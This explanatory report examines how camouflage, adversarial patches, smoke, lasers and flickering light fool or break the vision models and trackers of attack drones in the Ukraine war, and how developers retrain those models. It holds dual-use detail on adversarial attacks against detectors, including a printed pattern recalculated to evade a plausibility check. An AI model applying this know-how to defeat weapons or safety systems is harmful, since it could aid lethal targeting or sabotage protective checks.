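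*CDUPatch* (2025) uses colour instead. Dark colours absorb more sunlight than light ones, so a printed pattern warms unevenly and a version of it appears in the thermal image. Black and white stripes on a truck might show up this way on a sunny day. The researchers photographed printed colour charts with visible-light and thermal cameras, trained a small model to predict the heat pattern from the colours, and calculated a design that worked in both kinds of image. Without the prediction step, the design's success rate in infrared dropped from 74 to 21 per cent against one detector.

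They printed the design on foam boards 1.2 metres square, put them on car roofs and filmed the cars with drones carrying both cameras. The boards worked at 10 to 100 metres and from every side, as long as the angle between the car's heading and the camera stayed below about 50 degrees. These distances are better than in the sticker experiment, but the outdoor evidence is mainly examples and ranges. The paper gives success rates of 72 per cent in visible light and 76 per cent in infrared in what it calls a real-world comparison. However, the first figure exactly matches one of its digital results, so it may not be a separate field measurement.

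Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would do little to counter the attack. In digital tests against YOLOv5, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the attack's success rate only from 76 per cent to 64 per cent. The same change would have been much more effective against Shrestha and colleagues' decal.

A pattern that needs sunshine should fade at night, when a crew most needs protection from thermal cameras. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining materials with different emissivities, such as aluminium at 0.15 and ceramic at 0.90, in a dartboard-like layout. In tests run only on a computer, it succeeded in 64 to 82 per cent of cases on drone images of vehicles, depending on the detector, and in an average of 56 per cent across simulated snow, desert and city scenes.

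Huang and colleagues argue that the contrast between the materials persists when the air temperature changes, because warming the whole patch increases the radiation from every part by the same factor. Their formula leaves out reflection, which is a serious omission for aluminium that reflects 85 per cent of the thermal radiation reaching it. With reflection included, the difference between two materials is proportional to $T_{\text{obj}}^4 - T_{\text{refl}}^4$, where $T_{\text{obj}}$ is the temperature of the patch and $T_{\text{refl}}$ is the apparent temperature of its surroundings. The contrast disappears when the two temperatures are equal and reverses when the patch is colder. The pattern should be clear on a warm roof under a cold sky, but it could be nearly invisible on a cool truck under low cloud.

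*AdvDyn* (2026) proposes surfaces whose emissivity can change electrically to suit the scene. That might solve the weather problem, but it would replace a cheap sticker with a device that needs power, sensors and a controller.

### What happens when the cameras disagree?

The benefit of a second camera depends on how the software combines the pictures. In an invented example, a disguise defeats the visible-light detector in 60 per cent of passes and the thermal detector in 50 per cent, and the failures are independent. If the drone accepts a target that either detector reports, it misses the truck in 30 per cent of passes. If it requires both to agree, it misses the truck in 80 per cent, but it also rejects unheated decoys. A pattern designed for both cameras would make the detectors fail together more often, so the drone would miss more trucks under the looser rule.

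Many newer models don't apply a rule like this. They merge the two images inside one neural network, and when the images disagree, the result depends on what the network learned from pairs that mostly agreed. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) exploited this by digitally moving vehicles a few pixels in the infrared image only, so that their positions no longer matched across the two images. A crew can't reproduce this shift by putting a sticker on a real truck. But the researchers note that differences in exposure time or frame rate can cause a similar mismatch in moving scenes, so it might occur without an attack on a fast drone with two poorly synchronised cameras.

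Smith says thermal sensors are now more or less standard on drones in Ukraine, but many of the sensors produce coarse images. Militarnyi's *Ukraine launches production of thermal imaging cameras for FPV drones* describes the Ukrainian Kurbas-256, which cost $250 each in batches of 500 and has 256 by 192 pixels covering a view 50 degrees wide. At 300 metres, each pixel covers about 1.1 metres, so a 7-metre truck is only six pixels long. At 100 metres the truck is 19 pixels long, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would hit it in less than four seconds. The image at 300 metres would be too coarse to show a small sticker, but it would also lose most of the detail that distinguishes a truck from a warm shed.

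A better camera can cost more than the rest of the drone. The blog Isegoria contrasts a $2,000 military imager with a $400 FPV drone, which is too cheap to justify one. The difference may shrink. *Four times pixels of anything before it* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian company Oko Camera is developing a thermal camera with four times as many pixels as earlier ones. If that means twice as many in each direction, a truck at 200 metres would look as detailed as it now does at 100 with the same field of view.

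## What can break a lock once the drone has made it?

Smoke, glare, a tree or a sudden turn can break a lock by making the target no longer match the image the tracker is following. Whether this saves the vehicle depends largely on timing, because a drone that loses sight of a truck one second before impact will probably hit it anyway. Videos from the war show armies using smoke and lasers against drones, but nobody appears to have published how often either breaks a lock.

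### How a tracker loses its target

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer drones that follow a person, calls the stored picture of the target the template. In each new frame, the tracker draws a box round the best match and scores it. Some box always scores highest, even when the target is out of sight, so the software also needs a minimum score below which it treats the lock as lost. If the minimum is too low, the drone may carry on towards the wrong object, such as a bush, and if it is too high, a puff of dust can end the attack.

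Blocking part of the view may not be enough to break a lock. Xie and colleagues found that trackers mostly kept following a person who hid behind an ordinary umbrella.

Glare and thin smoke reduce the target's contrast without hiding it, so many patches of the image match the template about equally well. Small targets are vulnerable to this because they have little detail to lose. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" said that successful locking often depends mainly on how many pixels the target fills.

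The target also grows in the picture as the drone approaches. Between two frames, its width $w$ changes by a fraction of roughly:

$$\frac{\Delta w}{w} \approx \frac{v\,\Delta t}{d}$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed, $\Delta t$ is the time between frames and $d$ is the distance. At 100 kilometres an hour and 30 frames a second, a truck's image grows by 0.3 per cent per frame at 300 metres, 3 per cent at 30 metres and about 10 per cent at 10 metres. Software can refresh the template as the target's appearance changes. But if a branch crosses the truck during a refresh, the branch becomes part of the template, and the tracker may keep following the branch with a high score.

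A similar object passing close by can take over the lock in the same way, with no drop in score to reveal the mistake. If one army truck overtakes another, the attacker may lose nothing by hitting the wrong one, but a jump to a civilian van would be much worse.

Unlike trucks, drones can dodge quickly. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Shoots Down UAV with Two Anti-Aircraft Drone Detection Cameras* describes Russian reconnaissance drones that use extra cameras to spot an approaching interceptor and evade it. The Ukrainian manufacturer DEVIRO says it has field-tested a similar module. How often these systems help a drone escape an interceptor is unknown, and the drone in the headline was shot down despite its cameras.

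### Coasting, searching and handing back control

When the score drops too low, the software can coast, which means steering towards where the target should be if it keeps moving as before. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the drone itself has turned and sped up, so that the software doesn't confuse the drone's movement with the target's.

Coasting works well for about a second. If the truck brakes or speeds up with acceleration $a$, the predicted position is off by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. For a truck braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, the error is 2.5 metres after one second and 10 metres after two. A drone aimed at the middle of a 7-metre truck would still hit it after one second of coasting but miss after two. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is blind for about one second if it loses sight of the truck from 30 metres away, and for about seven seconds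 from 200 metres. A late smokescreen helps a parked truck much less, because the truck stays where the drone last saw it.

If the truck doesn't reappear where the software expects it, the software can search a wider area. By then the truck may look larger or face another way, so the old template may match it poorly. A detector can help by looking for any truck in the area. Disruptive paint can matter again at this stage, because a detector that can't recognise a striped truck won't help the drone find it again.

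The remaining option is to return control to the pilot, but this requires a working video link, and jamming makes that hardest to maintain where drones most need automatic guidance. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist, told 112.ua that Russian jammers along the front now concentrate on the video signal, to cut off the operator's view just before the strike. Interceptor pilots face a similar problem. A Ukrainian defence official has confirmed that some of Russia's Shahed long-range attack drones now carry jammers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

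Manufacturers don't publish which of these steps their drones take. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The drone loses its control signal several times, waits for the pilot to confirm a target, then changes its on-screen message from "Aim" to "Attacking" and flies on without the pilot. The footage is good evidence that a lock can replace the radio link, but the drone never loses its lock, so the footage doesn't show how the software recovers from a lost one.

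### What strong light does to a camera

Each pixel on a camera chip collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, until it saturates and records plain white. The lens scatters some of the light onto neighbouring pixels, so even a narrow beam produces a broad white patch.

Early research on infrared cameras found that the patch's diameter increases with the cube root of the light's intensity, according to *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023). Doubling the diameter therefore takes eight times as much light.

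A steady lamp on a truck might hide the truck's outline, but it would also put a bright, high-contrast spot where the drone needs to aim, and a tracker could follow that spot. A light that turns on and off, or that washes out most of the frame, should be harder to follow.

A laser dazzler is meant to overload the camera while the beam is on it, and the picture normally recovers afterwards. A destructive laser heats the drone until something burns or breaks, which takes far more power and a beam held steadily on one spot. *Ukraine's newest anti-drone laser weapon is already on active combat duty* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes one destructive laser, Ukraine's Blysk. Another is the Chinese-made Silent Hunter, which a pro-Kremlin channel filmed in Russia's Belgorod region, according to *Russian forces use Chinese-made laser to counter drones* (Defence Blog, 2026). Neither weapon is evidence about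 dazzling, because a destroyed drone can't recover its lock.

Flickering light affects many cheap cameras in another way, because their rolling shutters expose the picture row by row instead of all at once. If a light switches on and off during a frame, some rows record it and others don't, which leaves bright and dark bands across the picture. A light that flickers ten times during one frame produces about ten bands. The bands are sharpest when each row has a short exposure, as on a sunny day.

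*They See Me Rollin'* (2021) recorded such bands by shining a flickering laser at a security camera, then added them to driving and surveillance videos. The bands hid objects from both detectors tested. Bands that shift from frame to frame should disturb a tracker too, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Lasers at Novorossiysk and lamps on Shaheds

The clearest footage of dazzlers in use comes from the Russian port of Novorossiysk on the night of 22 May 2026. Blue beams sweep towards a Ukrainian drone as it flies low over the harbour towards a warship, but the drone still hits its target, according to Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like*. The damage is less certain than the use of lasers, because two Ukrainian commands named different ships and The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Claims Attack on Russian Frigate Admiral Essen* calls the official strike video inconclusive.

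The lasers may never have been able to stop the drone. Video from the drone suggests that it was using a thermal camera, whose sensor doesn't respond to blue light. Laser Wars adds that the drone may have been flying to fixed coordinates, in which case there was no lock to break, and that fog weakens a laser beam. The episode shows how easily a dazzler can be used against a camera it can't affect, but it is weak evidence of what the same lasers would do to a drone tracking a ship with an ordinary camera.

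Infrared lamps on Shaheds may also be meant to blind the drone's pursuers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Infrared spotlight detected on Russian Shahed drone, likely to evade Ukrainian interceptors* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov published a photograph of one in January 2026 and said it was there to dazzle interceptor drones and aircraft, though he also suggested it might be a beacon for other drones. Kyiv Post says instead that the lamp helps to detect aircraft and drones. Fenix Insight's *Infrared dazzlers on Geran OWA-UAVs* reports lights on the wingtips of several crashed drones of this family and says it is unclear what switches them on.

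The lamps exist, but their purpose is uncertain and their effect is unconfirmed. They probably wouldn't affect a thermal camera. Militarnyi's *Russians Equipped Shahed with Infrared Searchlight to Blind Ukrainian Pilots* explains that they shine at wavelengths just beyond visible light, which night-vision goggles pick up and thermal cameras don't. It suggests that the most likely targets are helicopter pilots, whose newer goggles have some protection. A lamp also can't hide an engine's heat. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (2026), a Ukrainian drone veteran argued that this heat makes the newer jet-powered drones especially easy targets.

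No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a light or laser on a truck breaking a drone's lock.

### How much smoke is enough?

Smoke scatters and absorbs light on its way from the target to the camera. The share that gets through is:

$$T = e^{-\alpha c L}$$

$L$ is the length of the path through the smoke, $c$ is the concentration of particles, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly they block a given wavelength. Smoke also scatters daylight into the camera, which reduces contrast further.

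Suppose $\alpha c L$ is 3 for visible light and 0.5 for thermal infrared. The smoke lets through 5 per cent of the visible light and 61 per cent of the infrared, so a visible-light tracker may lose the truck while a thermal one keeps it. If a drone looks through twice as much of the same smoke, the figures fall to 0.2 and 37 per cent. A low drone looking along a bank of smoke therefore sees much less than one looking straight down through it.

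Fine smoke obscures ordinary cameras more than thermal ones because thermal cameras use infrared with a wavelength about twenty times that of visible light, which very fine particles scatter weakly. Smoke with larger particles, or with material that absorbs infrared, can block both. The War Zone's *Russian troops deploy huge smokescreen to hide from marauding drones* likewise reports that smoke blocks the view of ordinary cameras, while its effect on infrared ones depends on its composition.

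That 2024 article shows a Russian armoured carrier releasing smoke as a Ukrainian FPV drone attacks, but the video doesn't show whether the drone had a tracker. Smoke didn't save a tank and three fighting vehicles that advanced on Siversk in daylight, according to Trench Art's *Russia's Tanks Hid Behind Smoke*. Missiles, artillery and drones all hit that column, so its destruction is weak evidence of how smoke affects a lock.

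Fog offers a rough comparison with smoke. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian partial battlefield air interdiction enabled recent Russian advances in Pokrovsk* cites a senior Ukrainian officer who reported that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could infiltrate Pokrovsk at a time in rain or fog, and no more than 10 otherwise. These are one officer's figures, and bad weather also keeps drones on the ground. Hiding a whole area from drones seems to help troops a lot, but a single truck's smoke covers a much smaller area for a shorter time.

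Some Russian developers want to cover the drone's camera lens. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Reportedly Developing Blinding Shotgun Ammunition to Counter FPV Drones, Video* describes a test of a shotgun round that coats the camera in a sticky red compound. The round probably works only within a few metres, and at that distance a drone already on course for a parked vehicle would hardly need its camera. There is no footage of the round in combat.

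### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Xie and colleagues tested whether a printed pattern could mislead a tracker after the lock. The person being followed opens an umbrella carrying the pattern and points it at the drone, so the pattern, unlike paint, is not already in the tracker's template.

A follow-me drone keeps its distance by keeping the tracking box the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as farther away and moves the drone closer. The researchers calculated patterns that made the tracker draw a small box inside the umbrella, with high confidence. The drone should then stop at a distance of:

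$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

$d_0$ is the starting distance, $\lambda$ is the umbrella's size relative to the person, and $r$ is the fraction of the umbrella's width that the box covers. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.25, a drone that starts 12 metres away ends up 3 metres away.

The researchers had full access to four trackers. They simulated the approach by carrying a drone towards the umbrella from 6 to 12 metres away, stopping when the box regained its original size. Patterns calculated for a single distance never brought the drone within half a metre, but the two calculated to keep working as it approached always did.

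The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' software. Only one of the umbrellas worked. It drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres in 60 per cent of flights and to within 6 metres in 30 per cent, but never caused a collision. Two lighter drones, which normally follow from about 2 metres, crashed into the umbrella, one in 60 per cent of its flights and the other in 80 per cent. The successful pattern looked roughly like a standing person, which may be why it also worked on these drones.

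Unlike most studies of printed patterns, these tests showed real effects on drones in flight, but they don't show how to escape an attack drone. The umbrella keeps the tracker locked on and draws the drone closer, which is where an attack drone is already heading. To protect someone, a pattern would have to move the tracker's box off them or make the tracker lose them. Earlier experiments tried this with screens, paper and projectors, which Xie and colleagues consider impractical outdoors. Range is also a problem, because the umbrellas worked well within 20 metres and perhaps as far as 30 or 40, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 20 metres in 0.7 seconds.

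Software that checks whether a tracking box behaves plausibly offered limited protection. One check flagged the pattern in 61 per cent of cases, but in only 3 per cent after the researchers recalculated the pattern to pass it. Another still flagged 52 per cent of the recalculated patterns, but also flagged 66 per cent of ordinary umbrellas.

### Which replies need retraining, and which need new parts?

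Some fixes need neither. Longer coasting and a wider search require only changes to ordinary code, provided the drone has motion sensors and a fast enough processor. A camera with a high-dynamic-range mode, which preserves detail in very bright and very dark areas, can recover part of a dazzled picture. *SoK* (2024), a study of cameras for self-driving cars, aimed a laser into a camera from just below a stop sign 10 metres away. The detector missed the sign and labelled a building as a train, but it found the sign again when the mode was switched on.

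An optical filter can block a laser of a known colour, but lasers of other colours will pass through. *Learning to See Through Flare* (2025) cites work on more flexible protection, including liquid crystals that react to strong light by themselves and cameras that combine different bands of wavelengths. There is no public evidence that cheap attack drones carry either.

| Reply | Most useful against | Retraining | New hardware |
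|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial prediction | Brief loss of view | No | Only if motion sensors are missing |
| Searching again with a detector | Longer loss of view | Yes, if it fails on partly hidden vehicles | Perhaps a faster processor |
| Training on smoke and glare | Low contrast | Yes | No |
| High-dynamic-range mode | Glare | Perhaps | Only if the camera lacks the mode |
| Optical filter | Lasers of a known colour | Perhaps, because colours change | Yes |
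| Thermal camera | Visible dazzlers and some smoke | Yes, for a detector trained only on ordinary pictures | Yes |

Retraining can help only if some trace of the target remains in the picture, so no training can recover a truck from uniformly white pixels. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model could soon compete with the best human pilots even in smoke, but this is a vendor's forecast.

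A thermal camera avoids that limit by using different light, but new parts cost more than new software and take longer to arrive. *Ukraine's Bulava drone can now hunt in the dark* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that new batches of the Bulava strike drone have one camera for day and night. Drones already in storage would need a refit to get it, whereas a software update could reach both new and stored drones.

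## How do developers retrain a model after it has been fooled?

Developers usually fine-tune the model that failed, which means training it further on labelled images that include the new disguise. They then test the new version, compress it to fit the drone's chip and install it. Training may take only hours or days, but discovering the failure and collecting enough images of whatever fooled the model can take much longer.

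A drone's model parameters normally stay fixed in flight, so the drone doesn't learn from its own mistakes. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that people have to modify and train the models for new or complex environments. CSIS writes that the AI on Ukrainian drones was still limited to basic recognition and tracking, although it also describes systems that "learn from each operation".

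### A missed truck leaves little evidence

When the model misses a truck, it draws no box on the screen, so nobody has a particular reason to review that footage. Footage from an attack drone is also easy to lose, because the drone blows up and only the pictures it sent before jamming cut the link survive. The Russian V2U drones without modems probably couldn't send any pictures back.

Reconnaissance drones are a better source of footage for retraining. Their video goes into Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, where the Avengers software processes more than 100,000 streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. People still did most of the classifying and logging when CSIS studied the system. If an operator logs a truck that the software left unmarked, developers could find the mismatch by comparing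 the two records. It is unclear whether the Avengers team does this routinely.

There should be plenty of misses to find. Macaulay (2026), in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*, reports that Avengers detects more than 12,000 targets a week. If that is 70 per cent of the equipment in view, the rate the ministry gives, the software misses about 5,100 a week. (To calculate a detection rate at all, someone must have looked for vehicles that the software had missed, at least in a sample of video. Vehicles that people overlooked too would not count.)

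The way Delta sorts its video could make a good disguise harder to discover. CSIS reports that software ranks the live streams by how much is happening in them, and that streams over fairly empty fields drop down the list. If the software can't recognise striped trucks, it may rank a busy supply road low, and fewer people will watch that stream.

The painted stripes were easier to discover because pro-Russian bloggers posted photographs of the trucks, so developers could learn about them without a failed attack. But roadside photographs are poor training material for a drone's model. Hartnett and colleagues' detector, trained on everyday photographs, scored zero on aerial pictures of cars.

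### How many pictures does a new disguise need?

Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, an outside expert, estimated in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a detector would need retraining on "thousands of images" of vehicles in dazzle paint. A model that already recognises ordinary trucks may need fewer.

The number of separate sightings matters more than the number of images. A drone filming at 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they all show one truck on one road, they would teach a model little about striped trucks in general. If a developer instead keeps two frames a second from passes that last 15 seconds each, collecting 3,000 images takes 100 passes, ideally over different trucks and in different light.

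Developers' accounts also suggest that preparing data takes longer than training. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* follows Oleksandr, who spent two weeks preparing a dataset and then gave himself 48 hours to train two models with free YOLO software. He was building a first prototype, so he didn't have to find examples of a disguise that had just appeared.

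The team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network in military use that identifies aircraft by their sound, told CSIS that it needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone type. Updating a vision model is probably harder, because a truck looks different from every side and its crew can repaint it.

Large archives don't necessarily help with a new disguise. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to its library, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). By comparison, the Ukrainian ministry's 5 million annotated frames would fill only 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second. But DefenseScoop's article appeared 17 days after the first report of a striped truck, so the archive can have held few of them, if any. It should be more useful for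 teaching a model what ordinary trucks look like in snow, mud and dusk.

### Who controls the footage?

Ukraine's defence ministry controls the best-documented collection of annotated frames, most of which come from Delta. Its Avengers Labs platform lets approved companies train models on them. Applicants must sign a licence, have no owners or managers with Russian ties, own no business in Russia, be free of sanctions and stay out of occupied territory. These checks could delay a newcomer, but a company that already has access can start retraining for a new disguise as soon as pictures of it arrive.

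CSIS reports that a drone maker can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera, resolution and flight altitude, and train its model inside the ministry's protected environment. The company gets images similar to those its drone's camera will record, and the ministry doesn't have to hand over sensitive video. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), "Jack", the National Guard programmer, says that a secure central database makes development much more efficient. Without one, the only footage of a new paint scheme might stay on the hard drives of the unit that filmed it.

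Brave1, the government-backed technology programme, has a separate platform called the Dataroom. It runs on software from the American company Palantir and holds visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shaheds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 companies use it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. It should help developers of interceptor drones much more than developers whose models need to recognise striped trucks. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* says the millions of annotated frames are in the Dataroom, but the ministry's pages place the 5 million frames in Avengers Labs.

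Ukraine also opened its annotated combat footage to companies from allied countries on 12 March 2026, and Macaulay expects Ukraine to remain "the landlord of the data". The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* announces British access to the Avengers database under an agreement between the two governments.

Groups outside the state also hold footage. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours by December 2024, its founder told The Japan Times (2024). Enabled Intelligence offers its archive to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Companies can also use footage from their own customers or from social media. Social media footage is quick and free to get, but an enemy could post misleading pictures there.

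### Labelling errors and synthetic images

Labelling images of one new disguise needn't take long. If a person needs 20 seconds to draw and check the boxes in an image, 3,000 images take about 17 hours, or less than two hours for a team of ten. Labelling them accurately is harder. A training program normally treats everything outside the boxes as background, so if an annotator overlooks a striped truck in the corner of a picture, the program penalises the model for detecting it and reinforces the mistake the update was meant to fix.

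The Avengers team relied on volunteers and private companies for much of its labelling and wrote common standards to keep the results consistent. It also built models to help analysts annotate. These models help least with a new disguise, because a model that can't detect striped trucks won't suggest boxes for them.

The standards cover resolution, season and other details of the footage. Developers can use these details to spot gaps. If every picture of a striped truck dates from a sunny week in June, for example, the updated model may still miss the same truck in snow.

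Synthetic images can fill some of these gaps. Developers can repaint a truck in a real aerial photograph, or render a computer model of one from any angle and in any weather. Fang and colleagues used an image generator to hide vehicles from a detector, and a developer could use a similar tool to make training pictures of disguised vehicles. A rendered image also comes with an accurate label, because the program sets the truck's position.

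Simulated images still differ from real ones. Rendered stripes may be too clean, with none of the dust, motion blur or compression faults of drone video, and a model may come to depend on that sharpness. Macaulay describes this gap between simulation and the battlefield as one reason Ukraine opened its data to partners. Peter Kant, chief executive of Enabled Intelligence, also promotes his company's footage as "real — not simulated", though he has a commercial interest in selling it. Developers can check for the problem by testing the model only on real images, including some from conditions for which they had used synthetic images in training. It is unclear how much either army's developers rely on synthetic images to counter new camouflage.

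### Why can an update make a model forget?

Fine-tuning starts from the old model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce its errors on a chosen set of images. With familiar and new images in the set, the quantity that the program tries to reduce is:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + \beta\,L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ is the set of all the model's parameters, $L_{\text{old}}$ is its average error on familiar images, $L_{\text{new}}$ is its average error on images of the new disguise, and $\beta$ is the weight of the new images, from 0 to 1. If $\beta$ is 1, mistakes on plain trucks don't affect training, so the program may change parameters that the model needs to recognise them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

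The usual remedy is to mix the old training images back in, which works only if the developer still has them. A company that built on someone else's free model may never have had them.

CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies favour small models trained on small datasets, because these run on cheap chips and developers can update them quickly. The Avengers team found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate on drone video than one large model. If an update damages one of them, the others still work. But developers have to repeat the fix in every model that a disguise fools, and a small model may be less able to learn new appearances while still recognising the old ones.

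### Learning the stripes instead of the truck

A truck's stripes may be easier for a model to detect than its wheels, cab or cargo bed. If every boldly striped object in the training images is a military truck, a model can do well in training by labeling anything with bold stripes as a military truck. This could cause the false alarms on civilian vans and buildings that Branka Marijan warned about.

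The model might also fail again as soon as crews change the pattern. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) calls vision models' dependence on very specific features "brittleness". Retraining that replaces one such feature with another leaves the model just as brittle.

Developers can reduce the risk by adding pictures of harmless striped objects, such as delivery vans, road barriers and painted walls, to the training set without target boxes. They then need separate tests for old cases, new cases and civilian scenes. The results below are invented, and all three versions use the same confidence threshold.

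| Test images | Old model | Fine-tuned on striped trucks only | Fine-tuned on a mixture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 plain trucks | 180 found | 150 found | 178 found |
| 200 striped trucks | 90 found | 184 found | 172 found |
| 200 trucks in a pattern absent from training | 96 found | 104 found | 128 found |
| 1,000 civilian scenes with bold patterns | 4 false alarms | 61 false alarms | 9 false alarms |

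The version trained only on stripes finds 438 of the 600 trucks, compared with 366 for the old model, so a developer who looked only at the total would install it. But on a road where 1 truck in 100 has stripes, it would find about 75 per cent of the trucks, while the old model would find about 90 per cent. It finds more trucks than the old model only where at least 24 per cent of them are striped. The version trained on the mixture does so once about 2.4 per cent are striped. The share of painted trucks on Russian supply roads is unknown, so a hasty update could make Ukraine miss more targets than the paint does. It would also increase false alarms in civilian scenes about fifteenfold.

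These tests work only if the test images are independent of the training images. Neighbouring frames from one video are nearly identical, so a developer who splits them at random between training and testing will get an inflated score. Developers can avoid this by reserving all the footage from some flights, and preferably all the images of some trucks, for testing. The Avengers team follows the same principle by keeping a separate validation set, which CSIS says helps the team measure false alarms.

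Developers should leave some disguised vehicles out of the training examples of targets. *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a 15 June report from the partisan movement Atesh that Russian forces are increasingly making military vehicles look like civilian transport near occupied Henichesk and in Crimea. The partisans are a party to the war, but the tactic is plausible. If developers label such trucks as military, they teach the model that an ordinary civilian truck is a target. Retraining can't separate two vehicles that look the same to the camera, which would take other information, such as where the truck had loaded.

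### Fitting the update onto a drone

A model that passes its tests on a developer's computer may behave differently on a drone. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantisation. Using 8 bits per parameter instead of 32 shrinks a model with 11 million parameters from 44 to 11 megabytes and usually makes it faster. In its simplest form, the program rounds each parameter $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

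$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

With 8 bits and parameters between −1 and 1, stored values are about 0.0078 apart. If fine-tuning moves a parameter from 0.500 to 0.502, both values round to 0.502 and that part of the update is lost. Rounding can also lower a striped truck's score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.50. Developers can include the rounding in training to limit such losses, but they still need to repeat the tests on the compressed model, preferably on the drone's own chip.

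Installing the new model can then cause delays. Zvook's team updates all its microphone stations remotely, but a strike drone in a crate is probably offline, so someone has to load the new model onto it. A unit may end up with both old and new versions. If the crew can't tell which drone has which, developers can't use its reports of missed trucks to judge whether the update worked.

The number of products makes retraining harder. Brave1's online marketplace alone lists 46 AI products, including target recognition and terminal guidance modules, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Updating one company's detector doesn't improve the others unless the companies share a model or the new training images.

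### How Russian companies retrain

A Russian product called Mushtra-E is meant to automate most of this process. Kronshtadt, a maker of large military drones, developed it with GosNIIAS, a state aviation research institute that maintains a training database called Neuroset. According to CSIS, the system takes in footage, validates it, retrains the model and redeploys it. It has versions for airbases, field units and air force headquarters, and users can link them in a network.

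Mushtra-E accepts only data from the user's own drones. This keeps sensitive images away from outsiders and makes it harder for an enemy to plant misleading pictures, but it also means the model can learn only the disguises those drones have filmed. Automation doesn't solve the problem of missed vehicles, because a person or program still has to find them in the video.

CSIS treats the product as a sign of Kronshtadt's skill in computer vision, but gives no example of a unit using it to update a model in combat. Kronshtadt has often promised more than it delivered, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

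ZALA, the maker of the Lancet, also sells drones for monitoring energy sites, fires and floods. These drones run onboard recognition software called IRRA, and CSIS thinks that the Lancet's "Ira" aid is the same software because the names nearly match. CSIS argues that Russian companies with both civilian and military customers, such as ZALA, have larger and more varied datasets than purely military companies and can retrain their models continuously.

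Civilian footage shows roads, buildings and ordinary vehicles in different seasons, which could help a model reject things that are not targets, but it is unlikely to show a howitzer under a net. It is not publicly known whether ZALA uses its civilian footage this way.

CSIS writes that the Lancet's networks "appear to have been retrained" on larger and better datasets. It infers this from reported improvements in target recognition and in the drone's ability to hit weak points on many types of vehicle. The inference is reasonable, but a better camera could explain part of the improvement, and CSIS does not compare the old and new models on the same images.

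Russia may also be good at noticing failures. CSIS reports that Russia's private drone schools let operators test new systems extensively and pass their findings directly to engineers. An operator who sees a drone ignore an obvious vehicle on a training range can report a miss that might go unnoticed in combat.

### What is known about update frequency?

Public statements describe frequent changes but rarely identify a specific update. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* cites the Ukrainian ministry as saying that new data for training models arrives every day, but a company could receive new images daily and still release a new model only every few months. The article also says that a technology in Ukraine can go from an idea to real-world testing within weeks, but this claim is about military technology in general.

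The Avengers team's move from road cameras to drone footage is better documented, but CSIS gives no scores from before and after it. A new viewpoint prompted the change, rather than a disguise.

There is less public evidence of retraining in response to the striped trucks. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, predicted in the France 24 article carried by Modern Ghana that Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough of the trucks. Neither she nor the Brave1 spokesman who spoke to RFE/RL identified an actual update.

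## How long does a new disguise keep its effect?

Neither army has published how long its own or the enemy's disguises stayed effective. In principle, a disguise fools a detector until an updated model reaches the drones. How long it works therefore depends on how fast developers retrain the model, how often crews change the pattern, and how badly the old model performs on a pattern it has never seen.

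Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that any one paint job would work only briefly. Developers would retrain the detector on thousands of pictures of it, crews would change the paint, and the cycle would start again. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab, repeats the argument without adding measurements.

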